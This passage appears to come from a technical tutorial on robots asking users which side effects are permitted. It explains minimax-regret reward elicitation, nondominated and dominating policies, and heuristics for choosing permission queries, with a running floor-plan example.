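In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing the minimax-regret strategy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also proposed algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. Maximin is easier here because its adversary chooses only a reward, not a policy as well.

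The hardness matters more for side effects when more weights are uncertain. For a fixed robot policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the feasible set. If each of $k$ weights lies in an interval, that set is a box with $2^k$ corners. The switch example has seven unknown features (three doors, three boxes and the carpet), so it has 128 corners. A computer can solve the MDP at each corner and put the 128 resulting policies into a single linear program. But if every state-action pair has its own uncertain reward, an MDP with only seven states and five actions has 35 intervals and about 34 billion corners.

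### Policies that could turn out to be best

The 2010 paper replaced the mixed-integer program with a search through a list of nondominated policies, which are those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. All three routes in the example are nondominated. Even the long way is best if the carpet's weight is above 10 and the door's is above 4. If the robot knew that the door's weight was at least 4.5, the door route would be worth less than the long way under every feasible reward and would drop off the list.

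The adversary never needs a dominated policy, because its best reply is always optimal for some feasible reward. The robot doesn't need one either, because a minimax-regret policy can always put zero probability on dominated policies, as *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) explains. Zhang and colleagues' dominating policies are the counterpart of the nondominated policies under the prohibition. Each is safely optimal under some division of the unknown features.

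Once the list is complete, step 2 is simple. For each listed policy, a small linear program finds the reward under which that policy beats the robot's by the most, and the adversary takes the largest result. Regan and Boutilier compared this with the 2009 method on random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states, 20 of each size, giving each reward its own random interval. The new version took roughly a tenth as long. Xu and Mannor had proposed a single large linear program, which needed more than 100 seconds once an MDP had over 1,000 nondominated policies.

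These problems have far fewer states than the office robot's 400, and the comparison excludes the time needed to compile the list. Regan and Boutilier compile it with an algorithm called πWitness. It starts with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward and considers small departures from it, in which the robot takes a different action once and then continues as before. For each departure, the algorithm uses a linear program to search for a "witness", a feasible reward under which the departure beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward and adds the resulting policy to the list. The list is complete when no departure from any listed policy has a witness. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the length of the list, so the problem is hard when the list is very long.

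Their tests show what makes it long. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. With the number of states fixed at 64, adding features to the reward had a far larger effect:

| Yes-or-no features in the reward | Uncertain numbers | Average nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
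|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The times varied widely between MDPs, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. The floor plan with the switch has seven uncertain weights, but it would probably need a much shorter list than a random MDP of that size, because few routes through it make sense.

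The list of nondominated policies is a roundabout way to compute minimax regret once for a plain box of intervals, since eight intervals have only 256 corners, far fewer than the 6,116 policies. The list is more useful when the robot asks questions, because an answer that shrinks the feasible set creates new corners but no new nondominated policies. The designer can compile the list before the robot meets its user and reuse it after every answer.

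A partial list may also be enough. Let $\epsilon$ be the most the robot could lose, over all feasible rewards, by using the best listed policy instead of the best policy of all. Regan and Boutilier proved that the minimax regret computed from the partial list is too low by at most $\epsilon$, and that the resulting policy's true maximum regret is within $2\epsilon$ of the smallest possible. A robot with a partial list therefore tends to underestimate how badly it could do. If the list for the three routes left out the door, for example, $\epsilon$ would be 4, and the carpet's maximum regret would appear to be 2 instead of 6, the largest error the theorem allows.

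In random MDPs with 256 states and six uncertain numbers, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 2% after the first 500 policies. Generating them took just under two hours on average, but computing regret with them took less than 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a conversation with a user.

### Questions that narrow the intervals

Each answer to one of Regan and Boutilier's bound queries (is this reward at least $b$?) adds one linear inequality to the constraints that define the feasible set. This can lower a policy's maximum regret but never raise it, because the adversary has fewer rewards to choose from.

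In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier score each reward by multiplying the width of its interval by the number of times the current minimax-regret policy visits its state and action. They ask about the reward with the highest score and set $b$ at the middle of its interval. In the example, the robot crosses the carpet with probability 11/17, so the carpet scores 11/17 × 12, or about 7.8. The door scores 6/17 × 5, or about 1.8. The robot therefore asks whether a dirty carpet is at least as bad as losing 6 in task value.

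If the user says no, the carpet route is worth at least 4 and no other route can be worth more, so the carpet route's maximum regret is zero. The robot doesn't need to ask anything else, although it still doesn't know either weight exactly. If the user says yes, the carpet's weight is between 6 and 12. The maximum regrets are then 6 for the carpet, 5 for the door and 4 for the long way, so a robot that must choose one route takes the long way.

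Once the robot has settled on the long way, the scoring rule gives both the carpet and the door a score of zero because that route changes neither, even though learning more about either could still save time. A robot that may choose at random doesn't have this problem, because its policy still uses both shortcuts. If the robot may not choose at random, the designer could also count the changes made by the adversary's policy. The permission queries of Zhang and colleagues are simpler for the user, who only has to say whether a change is allowed, without rating it numerically.

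The 2009 experiments tested whether minimax regret is a good way to choose which questions to ask. According to Regan and Boutilier's 2010 summary, regret fell very quickly, and the method found provably optimal policies with very little information about the reward. They also reported that it was much more effective than maximin for choosing questions. Computing time was again the weakness because the mixed-integer program scaled poorly and the robot must recompute its regret after each answer.

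The 2011 paper handles this by changing the list of policies during the conversation. Each answer makes some listed policies dominated, and the algorithm replaces them with policies that the list was missing. To decide which to add, it divides the feasible set into regions, one for each listed policy, where that policy is the best on the list. The error from missing policies is largest at a corner of one of these regions, so the algorithm checks the corners and adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error. Unlike πWitness, this method gives an upper limit on the remaining error at every step. In random MDPs with 128 states, the error was well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies.

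Regan and Boutilier tested the method on a model of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. At each step the system can wait, give a prompt of varying intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The reward has terms for finishing the task, progress, delay and the intrusiveness of a prompt, and it contains 12 uncertain numbers. Regan and Boutilier kept the list short enough for the regret computation to take no more than one second, so it held less than 5% of the nondominated policies. They allowed ten seconds to revise the list during the wait for each answer.

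| List of policies | Questions until regret fell to 20% of its initial bound | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the questions began | almost 35 | Stalled at about 18% after roughly 40 questions |
| Revised after each answer | about 12 | Optimal policy after about 60 questions |

Sixty questions amount to five for each uncertain number, and all of them are about numerical values. The answers were presumably simulated, since the experimenters set up the rewards in much the same way as in their random problems. The result is informative about computing time but provides little evidence of whether a tired caregiver could answer sixty such questions consistently.

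### Rewards that add up feature by feature

This computation works best when a few numbers describe the reward. Seven yes-or-no features have 128 combinations, and without further assumptions a user might care about each combination differently. The side-effect formula used here needs only seven weights because it adds up a separate penalty for each feature. This assumes additive independence, meaning that how much the user minds one change does not depend on what else has changed.

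*Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, which Regan and Boutilier also published in 2011, builds on this assumption. It presents ways to question users about additive rewards in factored MDPs, along with exact and approximate algorithms for computing robust policies while parts of the reward are still unknown. Regan and Boutilier evaluated these methods in assistive technology and in autonomic computing, where computer systems manage themselves. With additive rewards, a household robot's designer can ask about the carpet once, and the answer applies wherever the robot is and whatever it is doing.

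But household preferences aren't always additive. If the user minds open inner doors only when the outer door d3 is also open, the harm of opening d2 depends on d3. A generalized additive model allows for this by giving small groups of features a joint term. The two doors would share a term with a value for each combination, and the carpet would keep its own term. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, developed minimax-regret questions for such models outside MDPs, for tasks such as searching product databases. Regan and Boutilier state that their nondominated-policy method extends directly to generalized additive models. However, each joint term adds uncertain numbers, and the list of policies grows quickly as these increase.

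Users may also find it easier to compare outcomes than to judge a number. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assume that the robot knows only the order of the rewards and that a tutor compares sequences of rewards for it. In the switch example, the robot might ask whether one dirty carpet is worse than two opened doors. The answer again gives a linear inequality on the weights, but this one involves two weights, so the feasible set is no longer a box.

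The factored form reduces the number of uncertain rewards but not the number of states, so the linear program for the robot's policy still has a variable for every state-action pair. In their 2010 tests, Regan and Boutilier factored the rewards but left the transition probabilities unstructured. The largest of these MDPs had 256 states, equivalent to eight yes-or-no features.

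## How can the agent find a policy that changes only what it is permitted to change?

A robot that obeys the strict prohibition has a simpler planning problem than one that weighs harm against time. It doesn't have to handle the uncertain penalties that made Regan and Boutilier's computations slow, and one linear program finds the best policy within the limits. The difficult part is choosing what to ask, because the robot has to work out which permissions could improve its plan and, in some houses, how to get a workable plan at all.

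### A linear program with forbidden states

The program that Zhang and colleagues use again describes a policy by its occupancy measure $f(s,a)$, the discounted count of visits:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{f \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a} f(s',a) = \mathbf{1}\{s' = s_0\} + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s' \\
& f(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S_{\text{off}} \text{ and every } a
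\end{aligned}$$

Here $S_{\text{off}}$ is the set of all states in which at least one locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The top line is the task value. The middle line, the flow constraint, ties the visits to each state to the arrivals there, as in Regan and Boutilier's program. Without it, the program could assign an enormous number of visits to the state where the switch is off, even if the robot had no way to get there. The last line, the prohibition, sets the number of visits to every forbidden state to zero.

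Together, the two constraints rule out any action that might lead into a forbidden state, because taking it would send some flow into that state, which the bottom line does not allow. They exclude an action even if its chance of dirtying the carpet is one in a thousand. In the switch example, each action has only one possible result, so such small risks don't arise. In a real house with slippery floors, excluding every risky action could leave the robot with no way to do its job. A designer could then replace the zero with a small upper limit on visits to forbidden states, but the robot would no longer be certain to leave the carpet clean.

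The prohibition also shrinks the program, because a computer can delete every variable that must be zero. In the switch example, the seven unknown features can be changed or unchanged in 128 combinations, and only the one with no changes remains. Zhang and colleagues warn that the program can still be intractable for a large MDP. Approximate methods can handle larger problems but may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality, or both.

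### Which permissions could matter?

Suppose the user told the robot whether each unknown feature is free or locked. The robot would add the free ones to its free set, solve the program again and get a new safely-optimal policy. A dominating policy is one that the robot could get in this way under some division of the unknown features into free and locked. A relevant feature is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy changes.

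The 128 possible divisions in the switch example lead to only five dominating policies, which are the five routes in the earlier table. Together, these routes change the carpet, door d2, and boxes b1 and b2. The other three unknown features are irrelevant, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. Door d1 is already open, and no best route moves box b3 or opens door d3, whatever the user permits.

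Which features are relevant can change as the user answers questions. If the user says that door d2 must stay shut, boxes b1 and b2 become irrelevant, because moving them only helps a robot that goes through d2. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot asking about one feature at a time should therefore ask about the boxes only if it is allowed to open the door.

### Running the search on the switch example

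The obvious way to find the dominating policies is to solve the linear program for all 128 divisions. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, builds up the list of relevant features as it goes and tries locking only those:

1. Treat every unknown feature as free, find the best policy and note which unknown features it changes. These are the first relevant features.
2. Take the smallest set of relevant features not yet examined. Lock that set, treat all other unknown features as free, and find the best policy.
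3. Add any new features that this policy changes to the list of relevant features.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no set of relevant features remains unexamined.

Features the user has locked stay locked throughout. The robot computes these policies only to learn what it would do with more permission, and does not act on any of them.

With the invented task values from before, the algorithm solves the program five times:

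| Features locked for the calculation | Best route | Task value | Features it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Across the carpet | 10 | carpet |
| carpet | Through d2, moving b1 | 6 | d2, b1 |
| carpet, b1 | Through d2, moving b2 | 5 | d2, b2 |
| carpet, d2 | The long way | 0 | none |
| carpet, b1, b2 | Through d2, around the boxes | 4 | d2 |

Four relevant features have 16 subsets, so the algorithm skips 11. It skips a set if an earlier calculation locked only features in that set and found a policy that changes none of the set's features. That policy is still permitted, and it is still the best because locking more features can never make a better policy available.

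Seven of the 11 skipped sets leave the carpet free but lock something else. The carpet route was best with nothing locked, and it touches neither the door nor the boxes, so locking them makes no difference. The eighth set locks only the carpet and b2. The best route with only the carpet locked moves b1 but not b2, so locking b2 as well makes no difference. The last three sets lock the carpet, d2 and at least one box. The robot already takes the long way when the carpet and d2 are locked, and that route changes nothing, so locking boxes as well makes no difference.

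None of the dominating policies in the original example takes the long way. If the robot has no other route, the program has no solution with the carpet and d2 locked, and the algorithm records that locking more features is pointless. It skips the same 11 sets whether or not the robot has another route.

### Why the search misses nothing

Zhang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that DomPolicies does not miss a policy that is best only when b3 or d3 is locked, even though it never tries locking either one.

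Let $\pi$ be any dominating policy, and let $L$ be the set of unknown features locked in its case. Split $L$ into $A$, the features that the algorithm found relevant, and $B$, the rest. The algorithm examines every subset of the features it found relevant, so it has a policy $\pi'$ that is best when only $A$ is locked. This policy changes no feature in $B$, because the algorithm would have counted any such feature as relevant and it would be in $A$. So $\pi'$ is permitted even when all of $L$ is locked, and since it was best under fewer restrictions, it is best under these too. Therefore $\pi$ is $\pi'$, which the algorithm already has.

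For example, suppose $A$ contains the carpet, $B$ contains b3 and d3, and the user locks all three. The best route with only the carpet locked goes through d2 and moves b1, so it is still the best route when b3 and d3 are locked too. The proof assumes that the best policy is unique. If two policies are equally good, the algorithm may list only one of them, but the robot loses no task value.

In the worst case, DomPolicies solves one linear program for every subset of the relevant features, or $2^n$ programs for $n$ features. This happens, for example, in a corridor with $n$ carpets in a row and a separate, slower detour around each. The best policy crosses exactly the carpets that are not locked, so each set of locked carpets gives a different policy and the algorithm can't skip any. With 20 carpets, it would need to solve over a million programs.

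Other layouts are much easier. If each of $n$ carpets lies on its own route to the switch, the algorithm solves only $n + 1$ programs, because it locks the carpet on the best route, then the carpets on the best two, and so on. In general, the amount of computation depends on how many features are relevant, not on how many are unknown, so a hundred ornaments in a corner the robot never needs to enter add no sets to examine.

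The algorithm needs more computation when rules are more detailed than "free" or "locked". If the user might let the robot move a box a short way but no further, the algorithm has to consider combinations of feature values, and in the worst case there are as many of these as there are states. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem safely, for example by assuming that the robot must always shut a door behind it even if the user would sometimes let it stay open. If the designer knows that all the boxes have the same status, the robot can ask about one and apply the answer to the rest.

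Stopping DomPolicies early may cause it to miss a dominating policy and lead the robot to ask a less useful question. The robot still cannot dirty a carpet without permission, because the safety of its actions depends only on the final program, which it solves with every locked and unknown feature off-limits.

### When every route needs permission

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' summary of the approach, the robot first plans with all uncertain features locked. If it finds a policy, it follows it. Otherwise, it asks which features it may alter and plans again. If the side effects are unavoidable, it stops work. This summary omits the main use of questions in the 2018 paper, where the robot already has a safe policy and asks questions to find a better one. It is closer to the problem in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), where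 the robot starts with no safe way to do its task.

"No safe policy" needs a careful definition, because a robot that stands still all day changes nothing and so satisfies the original program. The 2020 version adds a line:

$$\sum_{s \in S_G,\, a} f(s,a) \ge \delta_G$$

Here $S_G$ is the set of goal states, such as those in which the switch is off, and $\delta_G$ is the minimum discounted number of visits to them required. Because visits are discounted, this line also sets a deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal once after 21 steps counts as 0.109 and after 22 steps as 0.098. If the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, a threshold of 0.1 would exclude any route that takes more than 21 steps.

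Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two routes to a switch. In the version told here, the features are carpets. The upper route crosses carpets 1 and 2, and the lower route crosses carpets 1 and 3. A fourth carpet lies on neither route. The robot does not yet have permission to cross any of them, so it asks about one carpet at a time until it has permission for a whole route or knows that both are blocked. If both are blocked, it tells the user that it cannot do the task safely.

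The 2018 method chooses questions by regret, comparing the task values of the safely-optimal policies that the robot would have after the answers. This does not work when an answer may leave the robot with no safe policy, and so no value to compare. Suppose the designer treats failure as infinitely bad and lets the robot ask about two carpets at once. If it asks about carpets 1 and 2, the user may allow 1 and 3, and the robot fails where a different question would have succeeded. The same can happen with every other pair, so all questions have infinite maximum regret and the rule cannot choose between them. Giving failure a finite value would make the comparison possible again, but the choice of question could then depend on the number the designer picked.

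Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the robot's aim to asking as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Computing an average requires probabilities, so for each unknown feature $F$, the robot starts with a probability $p_F$ that the user considers $F$ free. The 2018 method uses no probabilities. Minimizing the worst-case number of questions wouldn't require them either, but it wouldn't help the robot choose its first question here, because whichever of the three relevant carpets it asks about first, some sequence of answers forces it to ask about the other two.

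Some recent evidence suggests that the number of questions matters for safety as well as convenience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software practitioners respond when AI assistants ask them for permission. In its survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about such requests over time, and the study suggests that this self-reported figure is probably too low. Users who approve requests carelessly are a poor safeguard against side effects. Participants also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Zhang and colleagues' basic method cannot represent such conditions because it treats every feature as either free or locked, though the more detailed rules they propose as extensions could cover some of them.

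### Why the order of questions matters

Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. A natural rule is to pick the route most likely to be permitted, then ask about the carpet on that route most likely to be free. Each route has a 0.3 probability of being permitted, so the robot starts by asking about carpet 2 or 3.

Say it starts with carpet 2. If the user says yes, the robot asks about carpet 1, and either answer settles the matter. If the user says no, only the lower route is left, and the robot asks about carpet 3 and then, if that is free, about carpet 1. The expected number of questions is

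$$1 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (1 + 0.6 \times 1) = 2.24$$

It does better to start with carpet 1, even though the user is less likely to permit it. Both routes cross that carpet, so half the time one answer ends the conversation. Otherwise the robot asks about carpet 2 and, if that is locked, carpet 3:

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4 \times 1) = 1.7$$

The robot can find the best order of questions in general by treating the conversation as an MDP. Each state records whether each relevant feature is free, locked or still unknown, each action is a question, and the user's answer determines the next state. With $n$ relevant features there are up to $3^n$ states, or almost 4.8 million for 14 features. Zhang and colleagues used this method as a benchmark and looked for a faster one.

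### Two covering problems

They started from the two ways a conversation can end. The robot knows that no safe policy exists when every dominating policy changes at least one feature that the user has locked. In the example, this happens if carpet 1 is locked, or if carpets 2 and 3 both are. This is a set-cover problem, in which one picks as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. The items here are locked features, and the sets are the lists of features that the dominating policies change, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

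Proving that a safe policy exists is also a set-cover problem, but with a different collection of sets. Zhang and colleagues adapted the irreducible infeasible set, a concept from linear programming, to features. The adapted version, here called a blocking set, is a group of unknown features that blocks every route if all of them are locked and everything else is free, but no longer does so once any one of them is free. The example has two blocking sets, {1} and {2, 3}. The robot has a safe policy once it knows of at least one free feature in each.

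| What the robot wants to show | Sets to cover | Features that cover them |
|---|---|---|
| No safe policy exists | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | Locked |
| A safe policy exists | {1} and {2, 3} | Free |

The robot can choose only which feature to ask about, whereas the planner in an ordinary set-cover problem chooses which items to use. The user's answer determines which collection the feature helps to cover. If carpet 1 turns out to be free, it covers {1} in the second collection. The robot then deletes it from both sets in the first collection, because it can no longer help to show that the routes are blocked.

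The same problem appears elsewhere in computer science. The condition for a safe policy can be written as a logical formula, "(1 and 2) or (1 and 3)", with one bracket for each route. *Evaluation of DNF Formulas* (2013) studies how to find out whether such a formula is true with the least expected effort, when some items may take more effort to learn than others. If every item takes the same effort, this is the robot's problem. The paper proves that for any fixed number of brackets, the best order of questions can be found in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The exponential computation time of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is therefore avoidable in a house with only a few routes. The paper also describes earlier work showing that the problem is easier when the formula is also available as an "and" of "or" brackets. The blocking sets supply this second version,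 which is "1 and (2 or 3)".

### Choosing the next question

Zhang and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing the next question. Their set-cover heuristic scores each feature by the progress it is likely to make on both collections:

$$h_{SC} = p_F \times \frac{\text{blocking sets with the feature}}{\text{blocking sets left}} + (1 - p_F) \times \frac{\text{routes with the feature}}{\text{routes left}}$$

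Carpet 1 is in one of the two blocking sets and on both routes (dominating policies), so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Carpets 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot asks about carpet 1, which is the best first question.

Zhang and colleagues proved that progress on each collection is adaptive submodular, which means that the expected gain from asking about a feature never increases as more answers come in. Golovin and Krause had shown in 2011 that when this holds, a greedy rule that always picks the question with the largest expected gain is close to optimal. But their result applies to one collection at a time. If the robot knew that a safe policy existed, it could concentrate on the blocking sets, but it learns which collection it can cover only at the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected near-optimal results when the probabilities are close to 0 or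 1 but had no guarantee for the cases in between.

The heuristic can also go wrong at fairly extreme probabilities if they differ between features. Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each. Carpet 1 scores 0.55 and the others 0.5, so the robot asks about carpet 1 first. The answer is probably yes, and the robot then usually has to ask about both of the other carpets, for an average of 2.71 questions. Since a safe policy is unlikely, the robot should first try to prove that none exists. Starting with carpet 2 and, if it is locked, asking about carpet 3 next takes an average of 2.09 questions.

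Their inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic takes account of how likely each ending is. For a given state of knowledge, it estimates the number of questions still to come:

$$ICR = P(\text{safe policy}) \times \frac{\text{blocking sets left}}{\text{most that one question covers}} + P(\text{none}) \times \frac{\text{routes left}}{\text{most that one question covers}}$$

"Most that one question covers" is the largest number of sets in that collection that any single question covers on average. For example, if one question covers at most half a set, covering two sets takes at least four questions. For each question, the robot computes the estimate under both possible answers and averages the two, weighted by the feature's probability. It then picks the question with the lowest average.

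In the example, the formula estimates 3.33 further questions for carpet 1 and 1.21 for carpet 2, so the robot correctly starts with carpet 2. The true numbers are 1.71 and 1.09. The estimate for carpet 1 is much too high because each half of the formula is a lower bound, but their sum need not be. The rule also takes longer to compute, since the robot has to go through every remaining division of the unknown features to find the probability that a safe policy exists.

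### An error in the formula for blocking sets

Both heuristics need the list of blocking sets. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for deriving it from $S_{rel}$, the collection of feature sets that the dominating policies change:

$$S_{IIS} = \{\Phi \subseteq \Phi_{rel} : |\Phi \cap \Phi'| = 1 \text{ for all } \Phi' \in S_{rel}\}$$

In words, a blocking set shares exactly one feature with every route. This works for the two routes above but does not appear to match the paper's own definition in general.

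Suppose three routes cross carpets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. If carpets 1 and 2 are locked, every route is blocked, and freeing either carpet opens a route. So {1, 2} is a blocking set by the definition, and by symmetry so are {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The formula gives no blocking sets, because it requires a set to share exactly one carpet with each route, for a total of three overlaps. Each carpet lies on exactly two routes, so the total for any set of carpets is even.

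The formula can also give an incomplete list. With routes {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, it gives the blocking sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} but omits {2, 3}, which contains both features of the middle route. If the user frees carpets 1 and 4, each listed set contains a freed carpet, but every route still includes at least one carpet the robot doesn't have permission to change.

This matters because the basic algorithm concludes that a safe policy exists once no uncovered blocking set is left. With the three routes that share carpets in pairs, it would reach this conclusion before the robot had asked anything. The robot still would not dirty a carpet, because its last step is to solve the linear program with all unknown features off-limits. That program would have no solution, so the robot would stall instead of asking.

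Using the definition directly fixes this. A blocking set must share at least one feature with every route, and removing any one of its features must break this property. Zhang and colleagues report no stalls in their experiments, so their code may have followed the definition.

### Tests on random floor plans

Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristics on a 6 by 6 grid with carpets and five walls placed at random. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to turn off a switch in the top right. Each carpet is a separate unknown feature. The first experiment used 10 to 14 carpets, each with its own probability of being free, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each data point is an average over 200 floor plans.

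Both heuristics needed almost as few questions as the optimal method, with the inverse-coverage-ratio rule slightly closer. They also beat the simpler rules, including the one that starts with the route most likely to be permitted. With 14 carpets, the optimal method took about 41 seconds to choose each question, a long wait for a user, while the heuristics were far quicker. However, the methods averaged only about one and a half to three questions on these grids, so even a poor rule asked the user little more than one extra question.

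The second experiment kept 14 carpets but drew the probabilities from narrower ranges, such as 0 to 0.5 or 0.1 to 0.6. The two heuristics stayed close to optimal in all of them. A rule that used only blocking sets did well when most carpets were probably free, and one that used only routes did well when most were probably locked. Another rule selected questions based on how much they could change the probability that a safe policy exists. It had nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment but did much worse in some of these ranges.

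A larger test used a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls. Listing all the dominating policies would have taken too long, so the robot spent five seconds making a partial list and chose its questions from that. It then used the linear program to check whether it had a safe policy, because it couldn't tell from a partial list. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule again did best. The comparison here was with an "oracle" that knows all the user's wishes in advance and asks only the questions needed to confirm the outcome. No real robot could match the oracle, so the test shows which heuristic is better but not how far either is from the best possible method.

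These experiments had no human users. The robot also treated each carpet as independent of the others, although someone who minds a dirty carpet in the hall will probably mind one in the bedroom. A robot that could learn from such patterns might need to ask fewer questions than this one did. But it would need a source for its starting probabilities, and the experiments did not test what happens when those are wrong.

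The heuristics also ignore how good the routes are. In the switch example without the long way, the carpet and d2 together form the only blocking set. If every unknown feature is equally likely to be free or locked, the robot needs 1.5 questions on average whichever of the two it asks about first, but the set-cover heuristic gives d2 a score of 0.875 and the carpet 0.625, because three of the four routes go through the door. If the user lets it open d2, the robot stops asking and takes the route around the boxes, which is worth 4, without learning whether it could have taken the route across the carpet, which is worth 10. Zhang and colleagues left the value of the routes to future work, and suggested that a robot that can ask more questions after finding its first safe policy should switch to the 2018 method.

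## Which permissions are worth asking for?

A robot that already has a safe route, such as the long way round in the switch example, can do its job without asking anything. Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied how such a robot should use a single interruption. Before it moves, it may ask the user about $k$ unknown features, and the user says whether it may change each one. With $k = 2$, it could ask about boxes b1 and b2 and learn that it may move b1 but not b2.

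The robot uses minimax regret only to choose which features to ask about. It still obeys the prohibition when it acts, so a badly chosen question can waste the user's time but can't cause a side effect.

### What a question is worth

Let $V^*(X)$ be the task value of the best policy that changes no locked feature and no unknown feature outside the set $X$. With the invented values used so far, $V^*$ is 0 if $X$ is empty, 10 for the carpet, 4 for door d2, and 6 for d2 and box b1 together. It is 0 for b1 alone, because moving the box helps only if the robot may also open d2.

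Suppose the robot asks about the features in a set $Q$, and $P$ is the set of unknown features that the user considers free. The robot then gets permission for the features that are in both sets, so the question leads to a task value of

$$u(Q, P) = V^*(Q \cap P)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the post-response utility. If the user would allow d2 and b1 but not the carpet, asking about the carpet and d2 gives a utility of 4, while asking about the carpet and b1 gives 0.

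The robot doesn't know $P$, so it compares questions by regret. Zhang and colleagues adapt the pairwise comparison that Regan and Boutilier used for policies. The pairwise maximum regret of $Q$ against a rival question $Q'$ is the most that the robot could lose by asking $Q$ instead, and the maximum regret of $Q$ is its loss against the worst rival of the same size:

$$PMR(Q, Q') = \max_{P}\,\big[u(Q', P) - u(Q, P)\big], \qquad MR(Q) = \max_{|Q'| = k} PMR(Q, Q')$$

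The robot asks the question with the smallest $MR(Q)$. These formulas contain task values only, with no penalty for side effects.

### From rival questions to rival routes

Applying the definition directly requires a huge amount of computation. With 20 relevant features and $k = 4$, there are 4,845 possible questions, and comparing each with every rival under every possible $P$ takes about 25 trillion comparisons.

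Most of these cases can't be the worst one. The worst case is the one an adversary would choose if it picked both the rival question $Q'$ and the user's wishes $P$ to make the robot's loss as large as possible. The adversary may as well lock every feature outside $Q'$. This doesn't hurt the rival robot, which asks $Q'$ and would never learn about those features, and it may hurt a robot that asks $Q$. After the answer to $Q'$, the rival follows some route $\pi'$. The adversary may as well also lock whatever $\pi'$ leaves unchanged, since this doesn't hurt the rival either and may hurt the robot that asks $Q$.

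In the worst case, then, the free features are exactly the ones that some dominating policy changes. If $\Phi(\pi')$ is the set of unknown features that $\pi'$ changes and $\Gamma$ is the list of dominating policies, the maximum regret becomes

$$MR(Q) = \max_{\pi' \in \Gamma,\ |\Phi(\pi')| \le k} \big[V(\pi') - V^*(Q \cap \Phi(\pi'))\big]$$

The robot already has the list $\Gamma$ from the search for relevant features. For each route that needs at most $k$ permissions, it works out how much of the route's value it could still get if it had asked $Q$ and the user had allowed only that route's changes.

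With $k = 1$, only two routes in the switch example can cause regret, because the routes that move a box need two permissions.

| Question about | Regret if only the carpet is free | Regret if only d2 is free | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| d2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| b1 or b2 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. With $k = 2$, all the routes count:

| Question about | Only the carpet is free | Only d2 is free | Only d2 and b2 are free | Only d2 and b1 are free | Maximum regret |
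|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, d2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Carpet, b1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Carpet, b2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| d2, b1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| d2, b2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| b1, b2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The best pair to ask about is the carpet and d2, with a maximum regret of 2. No route changes both, so the robot will use at most one of the permissions, but asking about both helps because the user may allow only one. If the user protects the carpet, the door still saves 4, and the robot misses only the extra 2 it could have gained by moving b1.

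### Regret against another question

The carpet question's maximum regret of 4 is measured against the best result that another single question could have achieved, so the robot can still end up more than 4 below the best outcome. If the user minds about the carpet but not about d2 or b1, the robot takes the long way and gets 0. If it had asked about d2 instead, it would have opened the door and walked around the boxes, getting 4. A robot that knew all of the user's wishes would get 6, but no single question could have led to that result.

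Regret more often compares a choice with the one that would be made with full knowledge. Viappiani and Boutilier, in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, studied systems that recommend products such as cars or flats while learning what the user likes. They measure a recommendation against the item the user would choose if the system knew the user's preferences exactly, and they score a question by the largest minimax regret that could remain after the answer. Applied to the robot, their measure gives the carpet question a score of 6 and the d2 question a score of 10. The ranking is the same as before, but in some houses it would differ.

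Another floor plan has four routes. The long way is worth 0, a route through a door is worth 1, a route across a carpet is worth 4, and a route through the door that also moves a box is worth 10. The robot may ask about one feature.

| Question about | Maximum regret against the best other question | Maximum loss against full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 1 | 10 |
| Door | 4 | 9 |
| Box | 4 | 10 |

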